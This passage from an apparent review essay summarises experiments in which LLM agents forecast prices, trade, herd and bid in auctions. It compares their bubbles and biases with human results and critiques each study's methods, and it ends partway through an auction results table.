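LLMs also extrapolate trends in real stock data, where their forecasts have no effect on the price. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) report in *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts* that LLMs expect short-run returns on individual stocks to continue, when in fact they tend to reverse. Changing the prompt did little to correct this. The LLMs also became more pessimistic when they saw prices rather than returns, so the format of the data can affect the result. In *Generative Agents and Expectations*, Gusella and Vicario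 (2025) had an LLM choose between fundamentalist and trend-following strategies for the S&P 500 share index between 1990 and 2020. Its choices broadly matched economists' estimates of how many investors used each strategy. But an LLM may remember how share prices moved in those years, which investors at the time could not know.

### A market built for bubbles

The price swings in the 2003 experiment were much smaller than those in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2008). In the 2008 experiment, six people advised pension funds on an asset that paid an average dividend of 3 guilders per round, while a bank account paid 5% interest. The fundamental value was 3/0.05, or 60 guilders. Participants knew both figures and could have worked this out, but bubbles formed in five of the six markets. The peak price averaged about 790 guilders.

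The price was the average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05. This is the positive-feedback rule above, without the noise, but participants had to forecast two rounds ahead because they did not yet know the current price. Suppose the last price was 100 and everyone expects it to grow by 10% per round. If they forecast one round ahead, they predict 110 and the price is about 108, so growth slows. If they forecast two rounds ahead, they predict 121 and the price rises by 18%, to about 118. That is faster than anyone expected, so the next forecasts will probably be higher still.

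The price stopped rising only because the program rejected any forecast above 1,000. Participants learned of this limit only when they tried to exceed it. Even if everyone forecast 1,000, the price could not go above about 955.

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment with 15 LLMs. In the first set of markets, all six agents in a market ran on the same model. The researchers ran between 6 and 20 markets per model and counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three rounds. The table shows the results for humans and nine of the models. Its prices are calculated from the paper's measures of overpricing.

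| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price | Rounds to reach the peak | Rounds to fall by half | Biased forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 204 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 | 69% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 430 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 425 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 255 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 187 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 40% |
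| o3 | 100% | 145 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 76 | 95 | – | – | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 60 | 66 | – | – | 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | 61 | – | – | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 60 | 60 | – | – | 0% |

The last column comes from a test of rational expectations. If a forecaster is unbiased, a regression of actual prices on their forecasts should give a line with an intercept of zero and a slope of one. Forecasters whose line clearly differs from this count as biased.

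Five of the 15 models formed bubbles: o3-mini, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B, o3 and, in some runs, Qwen3-32B. Seven others, including GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1, formed no bubbles but made biased forecasts. The remaining three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, forecast the fundamental value or a value very close to it. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 every time.

Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, behaved most like people overall. Its average overpricing, price swings and share of biased forecasters were roughly similar to theirs. But its bubbles grew quickly and collapsed slowly, while human bubbles did the opposite. The human averages are rough because they come from only six markets, but this difference is large.

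These results help make sense of two earlier studies that Saxena and colleagues summarise. Matteo Muntoni found in 2025 that older models were less prone to bubbles than people, and Ji Wang, Yongxin Xu and Leping Zhang found the same year that newer reasoning models acted as fundamentalists. Both findings fit the new results. Neither kind of model forms the large bubbles that some models in between do.

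### Are the bubbles speculative?

In theory, a bubble can form even when forecasters are rational. An asset can be worth more than 60 if everyone correctly expects its price to keep rising. The gap between the price and 60 must then grow by exactly 5% per round, which makes holding the asset as attractive as leaving money in the bank. Faster growth suggests speculation, in which forecasters extrapolate the trend and push the price up further.

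Saxena and colleagues therefore tested whether the gap grew by significantly more than 5% per round before the rise first slowed. It did in 80% of the human bubbles, 71% of OLMO-Think's, 95% of Qwen3-14B's, and all of o3-mini's and Qwen3-32B's.

The figure for o3 was only 17%, but that does not show that its bubbles were rational. They took about eight rounds to reach an average peak of 810, and at 5% growth per round the price would have had to start near 570. More likely, o3's prices rose too suddenly or unevenly for the test to detect fast growth in so few rounds. This does not as easily explain o3's low share of biased forecasters, so o3 may still be closer to rational expectations than the other models that form bubbles.

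### More reasoning made one model less stable

Qwen3-14B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off without changing the model. Saxena and colleagues found speculative bubbles in markets of Qwen3-14B agents when reasoning was on, but in none of the 40 markets where it was off. With reasoning off, 90% of the agents were still biased, but they extrapolated less aggressively.

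To find out why, the researchers left reasoning off and told the agents to look for accelerating trends, for instance by fitting a curve or working with percentage changes. Bubbles formed in 52% of 40 markets. This suggests reasoning causes bubbles partly because it lets the model spot acceleration and project it forward. But the prompt also told the agents to take their time and think step by step, which may have had other effects.

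Among the 15 models, those that formed bubbles tended to score in the middle on mathematics and science tests, and to predict steep rises when shown gently accelerating prices. Weaker models extrapolated too cautiously to start a bubble, while the strongest mostly calculated the fundamental value and stuck to it. This pattern is plausible, but the models are few and differ in many other ways. The test with Qwen3-14B is better evidence because only the reasoning changed.

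Memory and temperature mattered much less than they had for GPT-4. When the researchers varied both settings for one model from each group, each model stayed in its group. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles even when its agents could see none of their earlier messages. The only exceptions were two markets that combined a low temperature with a longer memory.

### What happens when different models share a market

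With one exception, single-model markets either always formed bubbles or never did. Markets that mixed agents running on different LLMs were much less predictable. Saxena and colleagues put six models in one market: two that formed bubbles in single-model markets (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two that were biased but formed none (R1-Llama and Gemma), and two that forecast the fundamental value (GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash). A bubble formed in 52% of the 50 runs.

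In some runs, the price stayed near 60 throughout. In 12% of runs, the price was relatively calm for the first 25 rounds and a bubble formed later, so a long quiet period did not guarantee stability. Lowering the temperature did not make the outcome predictable either. Bubbles formed in 55% of runs at a temperature of 0.3 and 41% at 0.7, though each setting had only about 20 runs.

Only two of the six models formed bubbles on their own, so other models must have joined in. In some runs the price rose well above 660, which would have been impossible if GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash had kept forecasting 60, even with the other four forecasting the maximum of 1,000.

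The researchers placed these two models, one at a time, in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents to see how their forecasts changed. Each began by forecasting the fundamental value and then switched to following the trend. The switch makes sense for the individual forecaster. If five agents forecast 600 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 489, and a forecaster who keeps saying 60 earns nothing until the price comes back down. People also make this switch. In an earlier experiment, one participant forecast the fundamental value for four rounds before following the trend, much as the heuristic switching model would predict.

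The two models switched in different ways:

| Market | Sixth agent's average earnings per round | Rounds to reach the peak | Rounds to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen3-14B agents | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Five Qwen3-14B agents and GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Five Qwen3-14B agents and Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

GPT-5 Mini moved gradually, first blending the fundamental value with the trend. This slowed the bubble but cost the model money, and it earned less than the Qwen3-14B agents around it, which averaged 406. Gemini 3 Flash based its forecasts on its predictions of the other agents' forecasts. It earned more than its Qwen3-14B rivals, which averaged 388, but made the bubbles rise and burst faster. It also seemed to have information about parts of the price rule that were not in its prompt, which may have given it an advantage.

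Neither model came close to the maximum of 1,300 points per round, so neither fully predicted what its rivals would do. They also did not prevent bubbles, which formed in every run with five Qwen3-14B agents and one other model.

### Do more capable models stabilise markets?

If every agent used GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash, the forecasting market would be very stable. This is the best evidence that more capable models stabilise markets, but it depends on all the agents being alike. In a market full of trend followers, a good forecaster has to predict the bubble, and can earn more by making the market less stable. Stability also doesn't rise steadily with capability, since models of intermediate capability formed the largest bubbles.

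Even in a market made up entirely of strong models, errors mostly cancel out in the average only if they are independent. Adding more models does not help if they all make the same errors. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and fundamental value could explain. The remaining parts were more similar between pairs of models with higher scores on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be.

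Whether this similarity does harm depends on the information the agents share. In simulated trading, where agents placed orders instead of forecasting prices, Ross and colleagues found that LLMs brought the price closer to the fundamental value when the prompt displayed that value and the commentary was neutral. When every agent instead received commentary that unanimously and falsely claimed the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, the share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The price also moved further from the fundamental value as more LLMs took part. The commentary told agents to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measures how readily they follow bad advice. In the forecasting market, the rising price alone drew GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash into the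 bubble, without any misleading commentary.

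## Do AI traders create bubbles and follow the crowd?

In the markets in this section, traders buy and sell the asset themselves with limited cash, whereas in the forecasting markets a computer set the price from participants' predictions. A bubble can therefore grow only if some traders pay the higher prices. AI traders have produced smaller bubbles than people have, but the size depends heavily on the model and the prompt. In an experiment on herding, AI agents acted on their own information more often than finance professionals did, but they also overlooked information they could have inferred from other traders' decisions.

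### Bubbles when everyone knows the value

Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published the classic bubble experiment in 1988. Traders bought and sold an asset that paid a dividend after each of 15 or 30 rounds, and everyone knew the probability of each possible dividend. Suppose an asset pays 24 cents on average in each of 15 rounds and is worthless afterwards. Its fundamental value is 15 × 24 cents, or $3.60, at the start and falls by 24 cents per round. Any trader could calculate the fundamental value, yet in 14 of 22 markets the price rose above it and then crashed.

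When traders made more offers to buy than to sell in one round, the price tended to rise in the next. Smith and his co-authors took the extra offers as a sign that traders hoped to resell at a higher price. Bubbles were less common among traders who had taken part before, but still occurred.

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) summarises three later experiments that looked for the causes of bubbles. Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl (2012) found that confusion about the fundamental value is a key cause. Weitzel and colleagues (2020) found that even finance professionals form bubbles, especially when a lot of new money flows into the market. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2021) found that trading experience alone does not prevent bubbles.

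Traders can easily misjudge a share's value when it falls every round, so some experiments keep the value constant. In the version researchers have used with LLMs, each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 unit of cash per round with equal probability, so the average is 0.7. Cash earns 5% interest per round. After the last round, the experimenter buys back every share for 14 units.

The fundamental value is 0.7/0.05, or 14, in every round. A share held through the last round brings in 0.7 + 14 = 14.7 on average, the same as 14 in cash at 5% interest, so the share is worth 14 at the start of that round. Working backwards, the same calculation gives 14 for each earlier round. A trader who pays 28 earns only 2.5% per round from dividends, so the price has to keep rising by another 2.5% per round to match the interest. If the trader still holds the share at the end, they get back 14, half of what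 they paid.

This design makes the value easier to work out, but it also adds a lot of cash. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares, or 25 units per share. Interest and dividends raise this to about 155 per share by the end of 30 rounds, so traders can afford prices far above 14.

### Six models against 342 people

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran three of these markets with each of six LLMs. Every market had 20 agents using the same model and lasted 30 rounds, after three practice rounds. In each round, the agents submitted their orders simultaneously, and the program picked the single price at which the most shares would trade. The agents also forecast future prices and wrote plans and insights to read in later rounds.

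For comparison, 342 people traded in 19 markets under nearly the same rules. They earned $20 plus an average bonus of about $10, and had 20 seconds per round to place orders. The table shows how far prices were from 14. The typical distance is the square root of the paper's mean squared error, and the human figure is based on the average price across the 19 markets.

| Traders | Average price | Typical distance from 14 | What the price did |
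|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.3 | 20.7 | Large bubbles, usually followed by a crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.5 | 5.1 | Rose steadily without a crash |
| Grok-2 | 18.2 | 4.2 | Rose, then crashed |
| Mistral Large | 15.2 | 2.4 | Rose slightly, then fell below 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.4 | 1.8 | Fell below 14, then recovered |
| GPT-4o | 14.9 | 0.9 | Stayed close to 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.7 | 0.7 | Stayed close to 14 |

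The human price peaked at 102, while no model's price went above 22. The reported distance of 5.1 between GPT-3.5's prices and the fundamental value is probably too high, since the average and spread of its prices elsewhere in the paper imply about 2.6. With either figure, all six models stayed far closer to the fundamental value than people did.

Henning and colleagues conclude that LLMs are generally "textbook-rational". This describes the size of the models' errors fairly, but is less accurate about their pattern. The researchers themselves class three of the six models, GPT-3.5, Grok-2 and Mistral Large, as closest to people because their prices rose in a bubble-like way. That judgement rests partly on how the graphs look, and Mistral Large's prices were slightly negatively correlated with the average human price.

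Some agents forecast bubbles that didn't happen. In the GPT-4o markets, the average forecast for ten rounds ahead was about 17, but the price stayed near 15. In the GPT-3.5 markets, the average forecast was about 25 and the price was 16.5. In a forecasting market with positive feedback, such forecasts alone would have pushed the price up. For the price to rise here, agents also had to place orders at higher prices, and they mostly didn't.

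The researchers then put all six models in the same market, with four agents per model. In two of three runs, the price stayed near 14. In the third, a bubble formed, much like those in human markets but with a lower peak. These results fit Saxena and colleagues' finding that markets of mixed models are hard to predict, but three runs are too few to say how often such bubbles form.

Trading only moves money between agents, so their average final wealth of about 679 is roughly what each would have had without trading. The most successful model, Mistral Large, averaged 690, and the least successful, Grok-2, averaged 669. GPT-4o had priced the asset almost perfectly in its own markets but came second to last here, with 671. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and they don't suggest that the models with the most accurate prices make the most money.

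The human benchmark has a weakness too. Participants watched an instruction video and answered five questions about the trading software, but they needed only one correct answer to take part. Some may have been confused about what a share was worth, which is a known cause of bubbles. Better-prepared people might have traded more like the LLMs.

### Fourteen models with familiar biases

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) used almost the same market but reached a very different conclusion, that AI agents trade much like human investors. They tested 14 LLMs over 20 rounds, in markets of 20 agents running on one model and markets of 24 agents split between two models.

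The first human habit they report is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost value. The agents were about 2 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the last price was above their average purchase price. What they paid has no bearing on what a share is worth now, so it should not affect the decision to sell.

This test may count good judgement as bias. It treats the four shares that each agent received at the start as if they had cost 14, which is also what a share is worth. If an agent has bought nothing since, it has a "gain" whenever the price is above 14, which is when a rational trader should sell. Ouyang and Sui adjust for the agents' price forecasts, but an agent that expects the price to stay high can still sell because it knows the share is worth less.

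The evidence that agents extrapolate from recent prices is stronger. When the price had risen by 10% in the last round, agents forecast about 3.5 percentage points more growth over two rounds, 4.7 over five and 4.4 over ten. These figures suggest that the agents expected a trend to continue for a few rounds and then level off, although Ouyang and Sui describe them as turning short trends into long-term shifts.

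The agents also acted on their forecasts. An agent was about 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer when its forecast for the nearest round was 10 percentage points higher. But Giglio and colleagues found in 2021 that human investors' portfolios respond only weakly to their stated expectations. Ouyang and Sui conclude that belief and action are more closely linked in AI agents, whose trading isn't limited by transaction costs or inattention.

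That is plausible, but one study measures how investors divide their money, while the other measures whether an agent buys in a given round. The format of the experiment may also strengthen the link. Each agent writes its forecasts and then its orders in the same response, so the model has the forecasts in front of it when it produces the orders. The people in the experiment by Henning and colleagues placed their orders before making their forecasts.

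Ouyang and Sui reproduced the 1988 market-level finding that extra offers to buy are followed by rising prices. Agents also traded more when their forecasts differed more, as theories of human markets predict.

The size of the bubbles varied widely between models. The price's typical distance from 14 was less than 1 for six of the 14 models, including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, but about 10 for GPT-4o mini and 11 for Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of Llama 3.3 70B. In the DeepSeek V3 markets, the agents' portfolios had nearly identical values throughout, which suggests that they hardly traded. Sharing markets with other models reduced GPT-4o mini's typical distance to about 7, but raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.2 to 2.9 and barely changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

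### How prompts enlarged or shrank the bubbles

To find out what drives the bubbles, Ouyang and Sui had another LLM score the agents' written plans and insights for 20 kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the agents wrote much more about following trends and reselling shares to later buyers. Some recognised that the shares were overpriced and planned to sell before the price fell.

The researchers then wrote a prompt encouraging each kind of reasoning and another discouraging it, and gave them to every agent in a market. The table shows some of the results, which appear to be average market prices. The figure was 17.0 without these prompts.

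| Kind of reasoning | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| "This time is different" | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Following price trends | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| Selling winners, keeping losers | 15.2 | 16.5 |
| Fear of losses | 14.1 | 16.8 |

The effects of encouraging or discouraging different kinds of reasoning are good evidence that instructions can cause or prevent bubbles in these markets. However, most of the 20 kinds made little difference, and some biases did no harm. Encouraging agents to fear losses almost eliminated the bubble, presumably because it made them reluctant to overpay.

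The discouraging prompts did more than remove a bias. The one against trend-following, for example, told agents to prioritize the constant fundamental value, so it is not surprising that prices moved closer to 14. Such prompts would be harder to apply to real shares, because nobody knows their fundamental value for certain. Ouyang and Sui nevertheless suggest that regulators could require them.

### Why two similar markets led to different conclusions

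The two studies' results differ less than their summaries do. Henning and colleagues compared the size of the agents' bubbles with the size of people's. By that standard, the bubbles in Ouyang and Sui's markets were also mild, since even the worst model's typical distance from 14 was about half the human figure. Ouyang and Sui ran no human markets, but tested whether certain patterns in the agents' decisions point in the same direction as in people. With tens of thousands of decisions, such a test can detect even a weak pattern, which may not move the price far.

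They also define bubbles loosely, treating any price above the fundamental value of 14 as part of one. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble only if the price stayed above five times the fundamental value, which would be 70 in this market.

The choice of models matters as well. In five of Ouyang and Sui's 14 single-model markets, prices strayed further from 14 than in any of the first study's, and four of those five models were not in the first study. But this can't explain everything, because the two models that both studies tested behaved differently in each:

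| | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 30 | 20 |
| What the prompt says about value | Dividends, interest rate and buyback at 14 | The same, and that the value is exactly 14 at all times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's typical distance from 14 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o's typical distance from 14 | 0.9 | 5.3 |

Strangely, the agents did worse when the prompt included the answer. They also had less time, and therefore less cash, to build a bubble, so something else must have raised the price.

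The rest of the prompt might explain the difference. Henning and colleagues warned agents more than once that shares bought for more than 14 near the end might bring in only 14. They also limited how far an order could be from the last price; in the human version, the limit was 20%. Ouyang and Sui's prompt has no such limit and shows only the last three rounds of prices, which may draw attention to recent trends. The companies behind the models may also have updated them between the studies. Neither study varied these details one at a time, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The comparison does show that a model's name is little help in predicting how it will trade unless the exact prompt and market are also known.

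### Agents that stick to a losing strategy

In both studies, every agent had the same goal of earning as much as possible. Lopez-Lira instead gave agents different strategies, often in a single sentence. One agent was prompted to act as a momentum trader, who follows price trends, and another as a value investor, who focuses on fundamental analysis. Other agents were optimists, speculators, or market makers, who offer to buy slightly below the market price and sell slightly above it.

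These agents traded in a simulated stock market where unfilled orders stayed open from one round to the next. The share paid an expected dividend of $1.40 and the interest rate was 5%, so its fundamental value was $28. In an example from Lopez-Lira, a speculator calculated this value correctly, saw that the last price was $29, and offered to sell at $29.50.

The agents took account of prices and dividends when placing orders, but followed their assigned strategies even when this lost them money. According to Lopez-Lira, LLMs don't try to make money unless someone instructs them to. Whether the market formed a bubble or reacted too slowly to changes in value depended on the mix of strategies.

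This makes it hard to say whether AI traders in general cause bubbles. A model that prices an asset perfectly when told to maximise its earnings might help inflate a bubble when told to follow trends. These results come from small demonstration markets, some with only six agents and 15 rounds, and Lopez-Lira did not run the same markets with human traders. But they are consistent with Ouyang and Sui's finding that instructions can change the price substantially.

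Lopez-Lira also warns that many agents with similar models or prompts might all respond to an event in the same way. Such agents would trade alike without reacting to each other, whereas herding, as economists use the term here, means that traders set aside their own information to follow what others do.

### When does it pay to copy other traders?

Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act one after another, and each receives a private signal that is correct 70% of the time. Everyone can see earlier trades, but not earlier signals. The price stays at 50.

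The first trader gets a good signal and buys, because the asset now has a 70% chance of being worth 100. The second trader also gets a good signal and buys. The third gets a bad signal. If the first two traders followed their signals, the bad signal cancels out one of the good ones, which leaves a 70% chance that the asset is worth 100. The third trader should therefore buy at 50 despite the bad signal.

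A fourth trader learns nothing from the third trade, because the third trader would have bought with either signal. The fourth trader is therefore in the same position as the third and should also buy, as should everyone after that. This is an information cascade, in which traders make the same choice whatever their own signals are. If the asset is worthless, there is still a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two signals are both good, in which case everyone buys it.

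In a real market, however, purchases push the price up. Suppose a market maker, who trades with everyone, sets the price at the asset's expected value given all the trades so far. The price rises to 70 after the first purchase and to 100 × 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84, after the second. A third trader with a bad signal values the asset at only 70, so they should sell. The price already includes what the earlier trades revealed, so the trader's own signal is the only new information and they have no reason to copy the others.

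Copying can be profitable again if the price adjusts too slowly, which happens when the market maker suspects that most trades come from people without a signal. The table compares the three cases after two purchases. The slow price follows the rule from the experiment described below, in which the market maker puts the chance that a given trader has a signal at only about 14%.

| How the price adjusts | Price after two purchases | Worth with a good signal | Worth with a bad signal | Best choice with a bad signal |
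|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50 | 93 | 70 | Buy (copy the others) |
| Fully | 84 | 93 | 70 | Sell (follow the signal) |
| Slowly | 58 | 92 | 69 | Buy (copy the others) |

### Do AI agents herd less than professionals?

Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested the last two cases in 2009 with 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London. They traded in groups of eight, and in each round the computer picked one of them to trade. Before learning their signals, participants said what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one, so the researchers could see directly whether the signal made any difference.

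In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated the experiment with four LLMs: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The AI figures are averages across the four.

| Decision | People, price adjusts fully | AI agents, price adjusts fully | People, price adjusts slowly | AI agents, price adjusts slowly |
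|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, good or bad | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade with either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Don't trade with either signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Do the opposite of both signals | 3% | 0% | Under 1% | 0% |

When the price adjusts fully, traders should always follow their signals, and the AI agents did so more often than the professionals. The rate ranged from 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 98% for Llama 3. When AI agents made the same trade whichever signal they received, they always went against the crowd. The professionals mostly did too, although some followed it.

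When the price adjusts slowly, the figure of 97% looks even better, but it partly reflects a failure to copy others when that would have been more profitable. Hansen and Lee call it rational to follow one's own signal in both versions, yet copying would have earned more in 37% of the agents' decisions here, and the agents never did it. Likewise, when the price did not adjust at all, they followed their signals in more than 99% of decisions, although copying would have been better in 38%.

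The agents' explanations suggest why. Nearly two thirds of them valued the asset from the signal alone, at 70 if it was good and 30 if it was bad. One agent with a bad signal wanted to buy at 15.52 because the asset was worth 30. But the low price reflected earlier sales, which were evidence that the asset was worthless. Given both the price and the bad signal, the asset was worth only about 7. The same mistake makes agents trade against the crowd when the price adjusts fully and miss good chances to follow it when the price adjusts slowly. Llama 3 rarely relied on the signal alone in its explanations, but it didn't follow the crowd either.

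Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI could lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding. Ignoring the crowd can be good for the market even when it costs the individual trader money, because each trade then adds new information to the price. But most of these agents seem to have ignored the crowd because they didn't notice there was anything to learn from it, not because they were resisting a temptation to copy.

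### Telling agents to maximise profit

Financial firms would probably set up their agents to make as much money as possible, so Hansen and Lee also tested AI agents they call optimal. When the price adjusted slowly, these agents copied the crowd profitably in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units of the experiment's currency. Hansen and Lee attribute this to guiding the agents towards profit-maximising decisions.

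Whenever copying was the best choice, the prompt told the agents that "it is optimal to follow the herd", and whether to buy or sell. The experiment therefore shows that agents can follow advice to herd, not that they herd in order to profit. They did not always follow the advice. Copying was the best choice in 82% of decisions, but Nova Pro never did it. A real firm could not write such a prompt, because it would not know when the crowd was right.

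Other tests in the paper are closer to an ordinary instruction to maximise profit, and they had almost no effect. One prompt described the agent as perfectly rational and told it to use all available information to maximise its payoff. With the slowly adjusting price, copying was the best choice in half of its decisions, but it copied in only 0.1% of them. An agent described as a professional trader who maximises profits for a firm never copied. Raising the stakes to a million pounds per unit of the experiment's currency changed little.

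Whether the agents followed their own signals could also depend on the signals' colours. In the original experiment, a white signal was good and a blue one was bad. Hansen and Lee changed the colours to green for good and red for bad, which made little difference, and then swapped them. With red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the opposite of what its signals implied in every decision, even though the instructions explained what the colours meant. Llama 3 began to make the same trade with either signal in half of its decisions when the price adjusted slowly, and often followed the crowd. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only one of the four that reasoned at length before answering, still followed its signals correctly every time after the swap.

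## Do AI bidders make human mistakes in auctions?

The agents in the herding experiment mostly overlooked what other traders' decisions revealed. In an auction, the same oversight can lead a bidder to overpay, because winning may mean that every rival thought the item was worth less. AI bidders do overpay in such auctions, as people do. But when bidders know exactly what an item is worth to them, older models often err in the opposite direction from people, and newer reasoning models hardly err.

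### Four auctions and the best bid in each

Suppose five people bid for one item. Each knows what the item is worth to them, and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. The table shows the equilibrium bid for a bidder who values the item at 100.

| Auction | What the winner pays | Equilibrium bid |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | Their own bid | 80 |
| Second-price | The second-highest bid | 100 |
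| Third-price | The third-highest bid | About 133 |
| Ascending clock | The price at which the last rival leaves | Stay in until 100 |

In the first three auctions, everyone submits a sealed bid at the same time. In an ascending-clock auction, the price rises in steps, each bidder chooses whether to stay or leave, and the last one remaining wins.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 100 to a bidder. Bidding 110 instead of 100 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between 100 and 110. If it is 105, the bidder wins the item but pays 5 more than it is worth to them. Bidding 90 instead of 100 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between 90 and 100. If it is 95, the bidder misses a profit of 5. Bidding 100 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do.

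Third-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid, exist only in the laboratory. Kagel and Levin (1993) introduced them in *Independent Private Value Auctions* to test whether bidders respond to the payment rule. If a bidder with a value of 100 bids 110 and the highest rival bids 105, the bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid, which is probably below 100. Bidding above value can therefore be profitable. It becomes riskier with more bidders, because the top bids are closer together, so the equilibrium bid for this bidder falls to 112.5 with ten bidders. In a first-price auction, the equilibrium bid instead rises as bidders are added, reaching 90 with ten.

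The clock auction and the second-price auction should produce the same winner and price, but the clock makes the best choice easier to see. A bidder who values the item at 100 risks nothing by staying in at a price of 90 and has nothing to gain by staying in at 105. In the sealed second-price auction, the bidder has to imagine what rivals might bid. The economist Shengwu Li formalized this idea in 2017, and Zhu, Shah and Parkes tested it on LLMs in *Engineering Simplicity* (2026).

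### The winner's curse

Some items, such as an oil field, are worth about the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much. Suppose the item is worth 100, and four bidders estimate its value at 85, 95, 105 and 115. The average estimate is right. But if each bids 5 less than their estimate in a first-price auction, the winner pays 110 and loses 10. Economists call this the winner's curse. In a second-price auction, the same winner would pay the second-highest bid, 100, and break even.

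To avoid the winner's curse, bidders must allow for the fact that the winner's estimate is usually too high. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) shows how large the correction should be. If estimates are equally likely to be anywhere from 20 too low to 20 too high, the highest of four is 12 too high on average, and the highest of seven is 15 too high. Bidders must subtract even more than this if they want to make a profit. They should therefore be more cautious when they have more rivals, although competition tempts people to bid higher.

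### How people bid

In a 1993 study, Kagel and Levin had business and economics students in Houston bid for items worth up to $28.30 to them. The table shows the results for auctions with five bidders, counting bids within 5 cents of the bidder's value as equal to it.

| Auction | Below value | At value | Above value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 92% | 8% | Under 1% |
| Second-price | 6% | 27% | 67% |
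| Third-price | 4% | 6% | 90% |

The students clearly responded to the payment rule, but not accurately. In first-price auctions, 78% of bids were above equilibrium, as were about 60% of bids in third-price auctions with ten bidders. A common explanation for high first-price bids is that cautious people give up some profit for a better chance of winning, but caution should lower bids in a third-price auction.

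In second-price auctions, students typically bid about a dollar more than the item was worth to them. They probably thought this would help them win without raising the price much, and they rarely saw evidence against it, since winners lost money only about a quarter of the time. In open ascending auctions, where winning at a price above one's value always means a loss, people stopped overbidding after a few rounds.

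The winner's curse is easy to produce. In 1983 Max Bazerman and William Samuelson asked business students to bid for jars of coins and paper clips. Each jar was worth $8.00. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Kagel and Levin recount that practice helps only partly. In one set of auctions, beginners lost an average of $2.57 per auction, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. Bidders with some experience made money in groups of three or four, but lost an average of 54 cents in groups of six or seven. Professional bidders from the construction industry also suffered from the winner's curse.

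People also respond to deadlines. Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels found in 2002 that last-minute bidding was common on eBay, where auctions ended at a fixed time. It was much rarer on Amazon, where a late bid extended the auction.

### Five models in seven auctions

Shah and colleagues reconstructed human bids from four published studies. For Li's second-price auctions, for example, they assumed that 50% of bids were about equal to value, 40% were above it and 10% below, roughly as Li had reported. They set the size of the overbids so that the average bid was 1.08 times value, then simulated bids from this model.

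The table shows the average error, which is the distance from the equilibrium bid as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. "Related values" means part of each bidder's value is common to all, so a bidder with a high value should expect rivals to have high values too.

| Auction | People | Llama-3-8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
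| First-price, unknown common value | 47.6% | 53.7% | 59.5% | 54.1% | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Second-price, unknown common value | 18.2% | 32.3% | 30.9% | 27.2% | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| First-price, independent values | 24.8% | 38.2% | 27.1% | 24.1% | 27.6% | 0.1% |
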